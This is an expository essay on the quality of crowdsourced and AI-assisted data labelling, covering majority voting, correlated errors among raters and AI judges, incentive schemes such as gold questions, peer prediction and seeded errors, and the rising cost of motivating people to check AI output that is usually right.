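Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested whether anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk could replace trained linguists. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, they collected ten labels per item on five language tasks that already had expert labels.

In one task, workers rated 100 headlines on six emotions and on how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers averaged the ratings of several workers and measured how closely the result tracked the experts' ratings. On average, it took four workers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise required nine, and even ten were not enough for fear. The 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total. The comparison somewhat favours the workers because it sets an average of several people against a single expert, and averaging would have helped the experts too.

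On tasks with definite answers, the researchers used the majority answer of ten workers. This answer was 89.7% accurate on whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which experts had agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time. It put pairs of events in the right order 94% of the time. On which kind of "president" a text meant, it differed from the expert label on only one of 177 examples. Nine of the ten workers had voted against that label, which was wrong because an expert had marked the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

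Snow and colleagues also tested weighting workers' answers, using expert answers to estimate each worker's confusion matrix. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event-ordering task across groups of two to ten workers.

These results helped make crowds a standard source of labels in language research, until AI models began to match them. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison that gave the crowd a fair chance. The researchers screened 415 workers, removed careless ones as they went, collected 20 labels per item on each of two interfaces and tried eight ways of combining them. The crowd's best score was 81.5%, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 alone. Combining the two raised the score to 87.5%, because the crowd was better at recognising sentences that reported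 findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else.

Today people often label a small sample, and a model labels the rest once its answers match theirs closely enough. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how research papers describe their human labelling. Twelve researchers coded 72 labelling tasks and resolved their disagreements by discussion, which cost about €88 per task in staff time. The best AI model matched the agreed answers about as often as two people matched each other, 79.9% against 79.2%. It then coded another 2,667 tasks for about €3 each.

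Experts also write the instructions that the models follow. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled cases where the models strongly disagreed and explained their reasoning, and an AI model rewrote the instructions accordingly. The models' combined labels matched the experts' 64.9% of the time with the new instructions, compared with 57.8% with instructions that experts had refined over six months. Some projects still mix people and AI in a single vote. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), two people and a model each labelled job advertisements, and the majority decided.

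### Why real votes fall short

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts in AI-written sentences were right 75.1% of the time on their own. They collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 90% for that many ratings, but the majority answer was right only 80.6% of the time. Counting ties as "inaccurate" may have affected the result slightly. Differences between the sentences alone could produce a gap this large.

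Suppose, with invented numbers, that four-fifths of the sentences are straightforward and each rater gets 90% of them right. The other fifth involve a popular misconception, and each rater gets only 15% of those right. Each rater's average is still 75%. A majority vote of five raters now gets 99% of the straightforward sentences right but less than 3% of the others, which makes about 80% overall, and a vote of a thousand raters would also get about 80%.

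Items that are merely hard also limit the gain. If everyone is right on half of the items and guesses on the other half, each rater again averages 75%, and so does a majority vote among any odd number of raters. The GLAD model allows for this by estimating each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability. In this model, a competent rater's accuracy on a yes-or-no item falls towards 50% as the item gets harder, but never below it, so the model can't represent a misconception that misleads most people.

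Raters who copy the same source cause a similar problem. If three out of five get their answers from one website that is right 75% of the time, they always form the majority, so the vote is also right 75% of the time. Dawid-Skene can make this worse, because the three always agree with the majority and so look like the best raters. *Max-MIG* (2019) gives the example of junior experts who have all taken advice from the same senior colleague. A chatbot can also be a shared source. Of 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI-written answers from crowd workers, 14 cited close similarity between different workers' answers.

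A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if raters always fail together. With φ at 0.3, five raters are worth 2.3 votes, and no number of raters is worth more than 1/φ, or 3.3.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine AI models from seven companies judged how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth only 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the models by accuracy added 0.2 percentage points, and Dawid-Skene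 lowered the result to 70.7%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. A system that sends people only the items on which models disagree would miss all of those errors.

People's answers were less alike than the models' answers. Across three datasets, Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The correct answer in these datasets was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, which raises the human figure. On disputed items, that answer may be only the more popular of two reasonable readings.

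Every method that scores raters against a presumed truth has trouble with questions that have no single right answer. People can reasonably disagree about whether a photograph shows someone in fashionable clothes, though Jin and colleagues note that there is still a wrong answer if the photograph has nobody in it. If 60% of people would say "fashionable", a majority of 101 raters will say so about 98% of the time. The label then looks almost certain, although 40% of people disagree with it. Dawid-Skene would treat the minority's answers as errors and give those raters less weight on later items. When raters compare chatbot answers, this would include people whose values differ from the majority's.

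## Incentive theory: paying for answers that cannot be checked

Paid raters choose how hard to try, but Dawid-Skene and similar methods treat a rater's accuracy as fixed. Someone comparing two chatbot answers can read both closely, or skim them and guess. The AI company sees only which answer the rater picks, so the pay has to make careful work worth the effort. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the company) pays an agent (the rater) for effort it cannot observe. If the company knows the right answers to some items, it can pay raters for getting those right. Otherwise it can only compare raters with each other, which can reward them for hiding what they see.

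### Gold questions as a contract

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that mixes n gold questions into a rater's work. The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater's results on the gold questions pass a test. The rater knows the rules and chooses the level of effort that maximises the value of the expected pay minus the disutility of the effort. The company sets the wage, the bonus and the pass mark to get the most valuable data for its money.

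If effort were fixed, a long test would be almost perfectly reliable. For a rater whose accuracy is comfortably above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck falls exponentially with the number of gold questions. If ten questions left a 20% chance of failing, 100 would leave a chance of about one in ten million.

But a rater who can hardly fail has no reason to be so careful. On a longer test, raters can let their effort slip closer to the pass mark and still expect the bonus. To get the effort it wants, the company has to set the pass mark just below the score that effort is expected to produce, so raters who work exactly as hard as it wants still fail now and then. Liu and colleagues prove that under the best such contract, the chance of failing a test of n questions shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from ten questions to 100 would then cut a 20% chance to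 about 4.5%, though these figures are only an illustration because the formula describes the trend for large n. The risk of failing costs the company money, because people want higher pay in return for gambling with their wages.

The company could instead drop the pass mark and pay separately for each gold question. Its loss from not seeing the rater's effort then shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. But it has less control over how hard the rater works, because no single standard decides the bonus.

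The model also implies two criteria for choosing gold questions. Their answers should be certain, because if careful people split evenly on a question, a "wrong" answer is no evidence of low effort. They should also look like the other items, or raters will save their effort for the gold questions. To find suitable pairs of chatbot answers, Liu and colleagues pick those on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. The two criteria can conflict, because the pairs on which a reward model is most confident are probably easier than the rest. A rater who skims might therefore pass the test and still get the difficult pairs wrong.

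Liu and colleagues tried this on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each. Two pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other half saw the same two pairs with a note telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys.

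People who passed the disguised questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the obvious notes, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, so disguised questions seem better at picking out careful raters. The experiment did not measure whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everybody was offered it. It also used only two gold questions per person, while Liu and colleagues recommend from a few tens up to a hundred.

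### Why paying for agreement hides rare faults

When a company has no known answers to check raters' work against, it can pay raters for agreeing with each other. This rule is called output agreement, and the ESP Game is based on it. It works well for labeling images for search, which needs common words, but badly when the valuable answer is rare.

Suppose checkers mark a chatbot's answers as "faulty" or "acceptable" and earn a bonus when their mark matches a peer's. One answer in ten is faulty, and each checker judges any answer correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A checker will see a fault in 26% of answers (8% real faults and 18% false alarms), and two checkers will both see a fault in 10% (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²). So when a checker sees a fault, there is a 38% chance (0.10/0.26) that the peer saw one too. If the peer reports honestly, marking the answer "acceptable"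 will match 62% of the time, so hiding the fault pays better. If every checker reasons this way, they will mark every answer "acceptable", and the company will pay every bonus without learning which answers are faulty.

The rule also penalises answers that only experts would give. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but types "lynx" because few partners would know the species. A lawyer who spots a subtle error in a contract has the same reason not to report it if the other checkers are likely to miss it.

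### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a repair in 2013. Each rater judges many similar items, and the organiser compares two raters both on the same item and across different items:

score = (1 if your answer matches your peer's on the same item) − (1 if it matches your peer's answer on a different item).

The second term penalizes answers that are simply common. These are the expected scores for the checkers above if their peers report honestly.

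| What the checker saw | Report | Peer gives this answer on the same item | Peer gives it on another item | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | "Faulty" | 38% | 26% | +0.12 |
| A fault | "Acceptable" | 62% | 74% | −0.12 |
| No fault | "Acceptable" | 78% | 74% | +0.04 |
| No fault | "Faulty" | 22% | 26% | −0.04 |

Honesty is now rewarded in both cases, most of all when the checker finds a fault. If everyone marks every item "acceptable", their answers match as often on different items as on the same item, so each scores zero. A checker who guesses without looking also scores zero on average, compared with about +0.06 for honest work.

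Correlated agreement, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends this to questions with more than two answers. It counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would produce. On a five-point scale, for example, a 4 and a 5 might count as agreement.

These rules assume that a checker sees either a fault or no fault, but faults vary in seriousness. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study raters who form a detailed impression but can give only one of two answers. Suppose a company asks checkers to report any fault above a certain threshold of seriousness, and pays them for agreeing with each other. A checker who sees a fault just above the threshold may expect most peers to place it just below, and so answers "acceptable". This raises the effective threshold, so a checker who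 sees a fault just above the new one has the same reason to answer "acceptable", and so on until nobody reports any fault.

Subtracting chance agreement can stop this slide, but often at only one level, and that level depends on what raters tend to see, not on the company's instructions. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer answer, such as low, medium or high, and letting the organiser convert it into a yes or no. They also mention that raters can agree on something irrelevant but easy to notice, like the first word of an essay. Finer answers do not solve this problem.

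### Peer prediction with scoring rules

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed the original peer prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. A rater reports only what they saw. The organiser uses that report to calculate how likely a peer is to give each answer, then pays the rater according to how well this forecast fits the peer's actual answer. The method works even on a single item.

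The payment has to follow a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster earns the most on average by stating their true probabilities. One such formula is

payment = a + b × ln(q),

where q is the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual answer, and a and b are constants. With a at 20 cents and b at 10 cents, the checkers in the example would earn these amounts.

| Report | Forecast that the peer says "faulty" | Pay if the peer says "faulty" | Pay if the peer says "acceptable" |
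|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 38% | 10.4 cents | 15.1 cents |
| "Acceptable" | 22% | 4.7 cents | 17.6 cents |

A checker expects to earn about 0.7 cents more by reporting honestly, whether they see a fault (13.3 cents rather than 12.6) or not (14.8 cents rather than 14.1). Someone who reports a fault earns more when the peer disagrees, because even after a checker sees a fault, the forecast of the peer's answer gives "acceptable" the higher probability. The rule therefore does not simply reward agreement.

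However, a rater who works carefully and honestly earns 14.4 cents on average, barely more than the 14.2 cents earned by one who says "acceptable" every time without reading anything. Miller and colleagues show that the organiser can make effort worthwhile by raising b, and can adjust a to keep the average payment reasonable. But if a check takes 20 cents' worth of a rater's time, b has to rise about a hundredfold, to more than $10. A single peer's answer could then change the pay for one item by more than $13, which few raters would accept.

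The organiser also has to know in advance how common faults are and how accurate the raters are, and the raters have to believe the same figures. A more basic problem is that honest reporting is not the only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. If every rater always says "acceptable", each earns 17.6 cents, and anyone who says "faulty" instead gets 15.1. This equilibrium pays more than honesty, but it is uninformative because the reports no longer depend on what the raters see.

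*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) showed how to remove this advantage for questions with two answers. An organiser can usually make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium by choosing the scoring rule carefully and changing the payments slightly. The organiser still has to know how the raters' observations are related.

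When the organiser lacks that knowledge, raters can still all swap the labels, saying "faulty" when they mean "acceptable" and the reverse. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that no method of this kind can guarantee that honesty pays more than such a swap. They consider the swap an unnatural and risky way to cheat because it requires extreme coordination.

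### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to do without the organiser's prior knowledge. Raters answer the question and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

answer score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share).

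The average here is a geometric mean. A second score rewards good predictions by adding up x × ln(y/x) over the possible answers, where x is an answer's actual share and y is the share the rater predicted. Only a perfect prediction gets the maximum score, which is zero.

The method relies on the fact that people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. They therefore have reason to expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common it is, even if they know they are in the minority.

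If a very large group of the same checkers judges one answer, those who see a fault predict that 38% of the group will report one, and the rest predict 22%. If the answer is faulty, 80% report a fault, while the average prediction is 34.3%. A report of "faulty" then scores ln(0.80/0.343), or +0.85, and "acceptable" scores −1.17. If the answer is fine, 20% report a fault against an average prediction of 24%, so "faulty" scores −0.19 and "acceptable" scores +0.07. A checker who sees a fault believes there is a 31% chance that it is real, so reporting it earns +0.13 on average, and hiding it earns −0.31.

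The original proof requires an unlimited number of raters. Kong and Schoenebeck also point out that the proof shows only that honesty pays at least as well as any other equilibrium, so other equilibria may pay the same. Later versions work with two or three raters, according to Lehmann, but tend to be more complicated.

### What people did when researchers tried it

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled experiment to test whether people settle on the honest equilibrium of a peer prediction method. They told Mechanical Turk workers a Halloween story in which a group of children visits a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. Each child secretly receives one sweet, then a clown asks each child what it was and pays them according to what all the children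 claim.

The players could not talk to each other, but they saw the payment table and a summary of everyone's earlier claims. Each game lasted 20 or 30 rounds. The researchers tried four peer prediction rules and a flat payment in 861 games with 1,988 people. Players received a $1 base payment plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round.

| Payment rule | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if all make the same claim | What happened |
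|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | All claimed M&M's in about 46% of games by the end |
| Three players, both kinds of match pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | All claimed gummy bears in 36% of games by the end |
| Four players, complete agreement pays less than near-agreement | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game settled on honesty |
| Four players, complete agreement pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
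| Flat payment, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the two three-player rules, at most about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. Players found the more profitable arrangement without discussing it. When both kinds of match paid the same, they settled on claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some said in a survey afterwards that they had done this on purpose. The four-player rules stopped people from all making the same claim, but only 16% to 20% of players were honest throughout. Players were honest much more often when they were paid a flat rate, with no reward for honesty.

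Kong and colleagues replied that the game didn't reflect how organisers would use the method. Reporting the sweet took no effort, so there was nothing for an incentive to improve. The experimenters also told players about the payments without mentioning that honesty was an equilibrium, while a real organiser would encourage people to be truthful. Lehmann adds that playing many rounds with the same partners gave players an unusually good chance to learn to coordinate. Gao and colleagues had themselves suggested that peer prediction may suit tasks where being truthful takes much more effort than acting strategically.

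These are fair objections to applying the result to hard tasks, but they do not fully explain what happened under the last four-player rule, where honesty already paid more than three times as much as making the same claim. Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium, as Kong and colleagues propose, may not help much if people cannot tell from a complicated table that honesty pays best.

An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, tested whether peer betting, in which people bet on other participants' answers, increases effort. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the right one. Before answering, they could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from the right box and learn more about it. People in the peer betting group did more of this work than people on flat pay, and people betting on the true answer did the most. The researchers explained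 the payments in full, without hinting that honesty was the best strategy. In a second study, however, peer betting lowered people's ratings of their own understanding of the task, and in a separate study a very similar method made no difference to honesty.

Paying raters to predict the answers of a more skilled group may also work. Lehmann describes a forecasting experiment by Karger and colleagues, with 1,284 people recruited through Prolific, in which some participants earned more for predicting the forecasts of proven experts. Their own forecasts were clearly more accurate than those of people on flat pay, and almost as accurate as those of people scored against actual outcomes. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) tested peer prediction on the online polling platform of the same name and found that it could perform about as well as prediction markets, where people trade on the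 outcome of events.

Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum have tested a simpler method, in which researchers tell people that honest answers will earn the most but do not explain the scoring. Shaw, Horton and Chen did this with workers on Mechanical Turk. Lehmann calls it the intimidation method and finds that it works fairly reliably. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people answering a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Those who had been told that honesty paid best said 47%, close to the 44% that people donated when the money was real.

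The claim that honesty earns the most may be false, because it holds only if the other participants are honest too and the theory's assumptions are met. An organiser who employs the same raters for months cannot count on them to keep believing it. There is a little evidence that seeing the scores encourages honesty by itself. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Nobody told them that honesty paid, but they saw their score change after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on.

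### Raters who copy a chatbot

Chatbots make it easy for checkers to agree without looking at the items. Suppose two checkers paste every item into the same chatbot, which calls 20% of them faulty. Their answers always match on the same item, and match across different items 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). Subtracting this chance agreement gives each checker a score of +0.32, about five times what honest checkers score in the earlier example.

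*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to handle raters who copy a chatbot's labels. The organiser also runs a chatbot on the items and groups them by the label it gives. The penalty for agreement across different items then compares a rater's answer only with a peer's answer to another item in the same group. Two raters who copy the chatbot's label agree as often across those items as they do on the same item, so they score zero. Raters earn a positive score only for agreeing about things the chatbot's label did not reveal.

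The cancellation is imperfect in practice because a chatbot can give different answers each time. Zhang and colleagues found that two runs of the same model still resembled each other after allowing for a third run. However, after allowing for the chatbot's label, two people generally agreed with each other more than a copier agreed with a person or another copier. This weaker condition was enough to make honest work pay better than copying some or all of the answers, provided the organiser used the same model as the copiers. It does not rule out more elaborate cheating, in which someone does the work and then mixes in the chatbot's answers.

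To test the method, the researchers replaced some raters in existing sets of human labels with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, others answered at random, and others nearly always gave the most common answer. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the method scored a randomly chosen real rater above a randomly chosen cheater about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for ordinary correlated agreement and 68% for Dawid-Skene. Its advantage was much smaller when the task was labelling social media comments as toxic, where it scored the real rater higher 91% of the time and ordinary correlated agreement did so 89% of the time.

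The models in these tests, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now far behind the best. As chatbots' labels get closer to people's, the method has less to reward. A careful rater who independently reaches the chatbot's answer on every item would score zero, just like someone who copied it.

### Raters who want to steer the model

All of these schemes assume that raters care only about their pay. Lehmann notes that people who also care about the decision behave very differently and need different incentives. Raters who compare answers for RLHF may well care about the decision, since their choices affect how a chatbot talks about politics, religion or their own profession. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes feedback for RLHF among the problems of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that work even when participants act in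 their own interest.

People might exaggerate their answers to shift an average. Suppose five doctors rate how cautious a medical chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the company trains it to match their average. Four of them answer 4, 5, 5 and 6. The fifth wants the chatbot to be at 6. Answering 6 honestly would make the average 5.2, but answering 10 would make it exactly 6.

If the company used the median instead, it would get 5 either way, so exaggerating would achieve nothing. More generally, when everyone has one ideal point on a scale and likes outcomes less the further they are from it, nobody can gain by lying under a median rule. However, the median does not reflect how strongly people feel. The protection against lying also depends on the options falling along a single line, and a chatbot's behaviour varies in many ways at once. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the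 1970s that when there are at least three possible outcomes and people may rank them in any order, any voting rule that never rewards strategic voting must follow one person's wishes. The theorem covers rules that involve neither chance nor payments.

Raters in RLHF usually pick the better of two responses, so they cannot exaggerate by giving an extreme score such as "10", but they can exaggerate by favoring one kind of response too consistently. A rater who mildly prefers cautious responses might choose them 73% of the time when judging honestly. Under the standard reward-model formula, that rate gives cautious responses a one-point lead. If the same rater chooses them 95% of the time, even when the other response is more accurate, the formula gives them a lead of almost three points.

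Gold questions can catch this only where one response is clearly better. Paying for agreement does not help if several raters want the same thing, since they will agree anyway. Larger rewards for honesty may help. In a theoretical model by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, such rewards make people more truthful even when they have something to gain by lying. One rater among thousands has little influence on the finished model, but the risk is greater with a small panel of specialists, where each person's answers count for more and the company may have nobody else qualified to check them.

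## Incentive theory: paying people to check an AI that is usually right

AI writes about three-quarters of the new code at Google, and engineers approve it, according to Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) in *Managing the Human Fallback*. A reviewer who approves such code without reading it will usually be right, and will be right more often as the AI improves. According to Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the cost of motivating the person therefore rises steeply as the AI's errors become rare, even where a person and an AI would do the best work together. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

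### Why careful checking gets more expensive

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general model of the problem. The AI gives a wrong answer with probability p. A checker sees the answer and chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost of c(e). If the answer is wrong, the checker corrects it with probability q(e); otherwise the mistake remains. The final answer is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

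Suppose the company pays R for each correct finished answer. The checker's expected pay, less the cost of the effort, is

R × (1 − p + p × q(e)) − c(e).

The checker tries harder until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns, which happens when

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′ and c′ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. Effort earns something only on the items that the AI gets wrong, so R has to grow in proportion to 1/p to keep effort the same.

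For example, suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, in dollars. An effort of 0.5 catches half of the AI's errors and costs the checker 12.5 cents per item. The condition becomes R × p = e. If the AI is wrong on 20% of items, an effort of 0.5 requires paying $2.50 per correct answer. If the AI is wrong on 1% of items, the same effort requires paying $50.

Nearly all of that $50 rewards the checker for the AI's work. Someone who approves every item without reading it earns $49.50 an item on average, while someone who catches half the errors earns $49.75.

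The result depends on pay never falling below zero, which economists call limited liability. If the company could fine checkers $50 for each wrong answer, they would have the same reason to try. At an effort of 0.5, fines would average only 25 cents an item, so pay of 37.5 cents an item would cover both the fines and the effort. But one missed error would wipe out the pay for more than 130 items, and few people would accept such a contract.

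If the company keeps its pay rate fixed, a better AI can make the finished work worse, as happens in the example at $5 per correct answer.

| AI error rate | Checker's effort | Errors left in the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the checker goes from catching every error to catching half of them, so the finished work gets worse. It improves again only as the AI becomes good enough to need little checking.

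### Spot checks, agreement and other rules based on accuracy

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond a fixed payment per correct answer. It applies to any rule that depends only on which answers are right and never pays less for getting more of them right. If such a rule must sustain some minimum effort however rare errors become, the expected payment grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. For people who don't mind risk, it grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). This is much slower than growth in proportion to 1/p. When the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, 1/p rises twentyfold, while log(1/p) rises less than threefold. However, log(1/p) growth is only a lower bound, and practical rules may require much larger payments.

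Random spot checks do not help, because the AI is right on most of the sampled items too. A company that inspects 5% of answers and pays only for those has to offer 20 times as much for each correct answer, which comes to $1,000 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The expected payment per item stays the same. Ordinary gold questions have the same weakness if the AI's normal answers appear beside them.

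Paying checkers for agreeing with each other can be worse. Suppose one of two checkers catches half of the AI's errors. When the AI is wrong, the other checker has a 50% chance of matching the first whether they correct the mistake or leave it, so looking for errors doesn't raise their expected pay.

The proof requires a single rule to work at every error rate, but a company that knows p can do much better by paying for flawless batches. In the example with an error rate of 1%, a bonus of about $82 for every 100 items without a mistake sustains an effort of 0.5 at an expected cost of 50 cents an item. But the company has to find out whether all 100 answers are right, which is largely what it hired the checker to do. Checkers who work as hard as intended also earn nothing for about 39% of batches. At an error rate of 0.1%, the batches would have to be ten times as long.

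### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to give checkers more errors to find. The company turns each item into a seeded error with probability ρ, and pays a bonus b whenever the checker corrects one. For a checker who doesn't mind risk, the best effort now satisfies

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e).

The checker's effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. In the running example, effort is the seeding rate times the bonus, ρ × b, so if 5% of items are seeded and the bonus is $10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The checker corrects half of the seeded errors, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10, or 25 cents an item. Because the checker can't tell which items are seeded, they also catch half of the real errors.

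| AI error rate | Pay per correct answer for an effort of 0.5 | Expected bonus per item with seeded errors | Real errors caught per 1,000 ordinary items | Bonus cost per real error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.50 | $0.25 | 100 | $2.50 |
| 5% | $10 | $0.25 | 25 | $10 |
| 1% | $50 | $0.25 | 5 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $0.25 | 0.5 | $500 |

Seeding known errors keeps the cost of checking each item constant as the AI improves, but the cost per real error caught still rises. If a missed error does $20 of damage, these checks are worth paying for when the AI's error rate is 5% but not when it is 1%.

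Seeding more errors motivates checkers, but checking the seeded items produces no new information. Yin and colleagues work out the best balance for a company estimating an average from labelled data on a fixed budget. With the cost and detection formulas used here, the company should set the bonus so that it spends as much on bonuses as on fixed pay. If fixed pay is 25 cents an item and 5% of items are seeded, the best bonus is $10, as in the example. If the bonus is instead fixed at $10 and seeded errors cost almost nothing to make, the best share to seed is about 4.8%.

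The researchers tested their full method, which also selects the most informative items for labelling, on data from an election survey and on protein data. To reach the same precision as the alternatives, it needed about 80% less money on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. The checkers were simulated and responded to money as the model assumes. The method still did better than the alternatives in a further test on the survey data, where the checkers made only 25% to 75% of the effort the company expected. It could therefore save money if real people respond roughly as assumed, but these tests didn't measure whether they do.

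### What seeded errors require

A checker's effort on an item depends on how likely they think it is that the item is seeded. If an item looks ordinary and they put the chance at 4% instead of 5%, their effort in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can always spot the seeded items, they have no reason to check anything else.

A company can make seeded errors by altering the AI's output or by reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Yin and colleagues consider the real mistakes harder to recognise as seeded, since nothing about them is artificial. But the company can reuse only mistakes that somebody once caught. If checkers always miss a certain kind of mistake, the company can't reuse it and never learns that they miss it.

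Altered output has to resemble the AI's real mistakes. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the company plants mistakes in 5% of items, about 84% of the wrong answers that checkers see are planted, so checkers will learn to look for whatever the company plants. Someone who reviews legal summaries with altered dates may check every date and skim the reasoning. The model has only one kind of effort, so it cannot represent this. Yin and colleagues think close resemblance matters less in work like proofreading, where finding a mistake takes much more effort than fixing it, as long as the planted mistakes take the same careful reading to find. Numerical answers are hard to alter convincingly because a small change may be within the acceptable margin and a large one is obvious.

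The model also assumes that checkers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. On yes-or-no items, a checker who reverses every AI answer without reading it will correct every seeded error and earn 50 cents an item, twice as much as an honest checker in the example. To prevent this, the company also needs gold questions that the AI answered correctly, and a penalty for changing those answers.

Like other gold questions, seeded errors require known answers, which may be unobtainable where the AI is better than any available expert.

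Finally, the model assumes that people do no checking unless they are paid for results. Many people take pride in their work or fear the consequences of a mistake, and a bonus may add little to these motives. For example, Jain and colleagues found no significant gain from an accuracy bonus among people checking facts without AI help. They were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it.

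*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who gain when a task succeeds and lose when it fails. The workers decide whether to use AI and how thoroughly to check it. Even though they care about the outcome, they check less as the AI improves, because checking helps only when the AI is wrong.

Workers' behaviour can change abruptly. In the researchers' illustration, workers get a task right 75% of the time by hand, and the AI gets it right 65% of the time. Suppose the task takes little effort by hand, valued at 1 in units where success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker. Someone with a checking ability of 0.35 on the model's scale does everything by hand, while someone at 0.36 gives everything to the AI and checks it quite carefully. If the AI's success rate then rises above about 85%, the second worker stops checking altogether. Workers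 make these choices without bias or misunderstanding, so training them to distrust AI would not address the cause.

### Using less AI, or fewer checks

A company can also avoid the problem by changing how it uses AI. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarising Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three responses that may be rational: limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, relying on AI alone and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The table for $5 pay shows why a company might choose the third. Relying on AI alone makes sense when catching an error costs more than the error.

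It also helps if the AI's mistakes are predictable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is wrong on 1% of all items. It marks a tenth of them as uncertain, and it is wrong on 8.2% of those and 0.2% of the rest. If checkers look only at the uncertain items, pay of about $6.10 per correct answer sustains an effort of 0.5. This costs an average of 58 cents per item across all items, compared with $49.75 for checking every item at the same effort, and it catches 82% as many errors.

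*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment that targeted pay in a similar way. People classified distorted images with AI advice. In one condition, they could earn a bonus worth twice the basic reward for solving an image correctly themselves, but only if the AI's confidence was low. This method needs no planted errors, but it gives people no reason to look for mistakes that the AI makes confidently.

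In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also recommends developing people's judgement about which tasks to leave to the AI, and making inspection faster or easier. In Yin and colleagues' model, halving the cost of effort halves the payment needed to sustain it.

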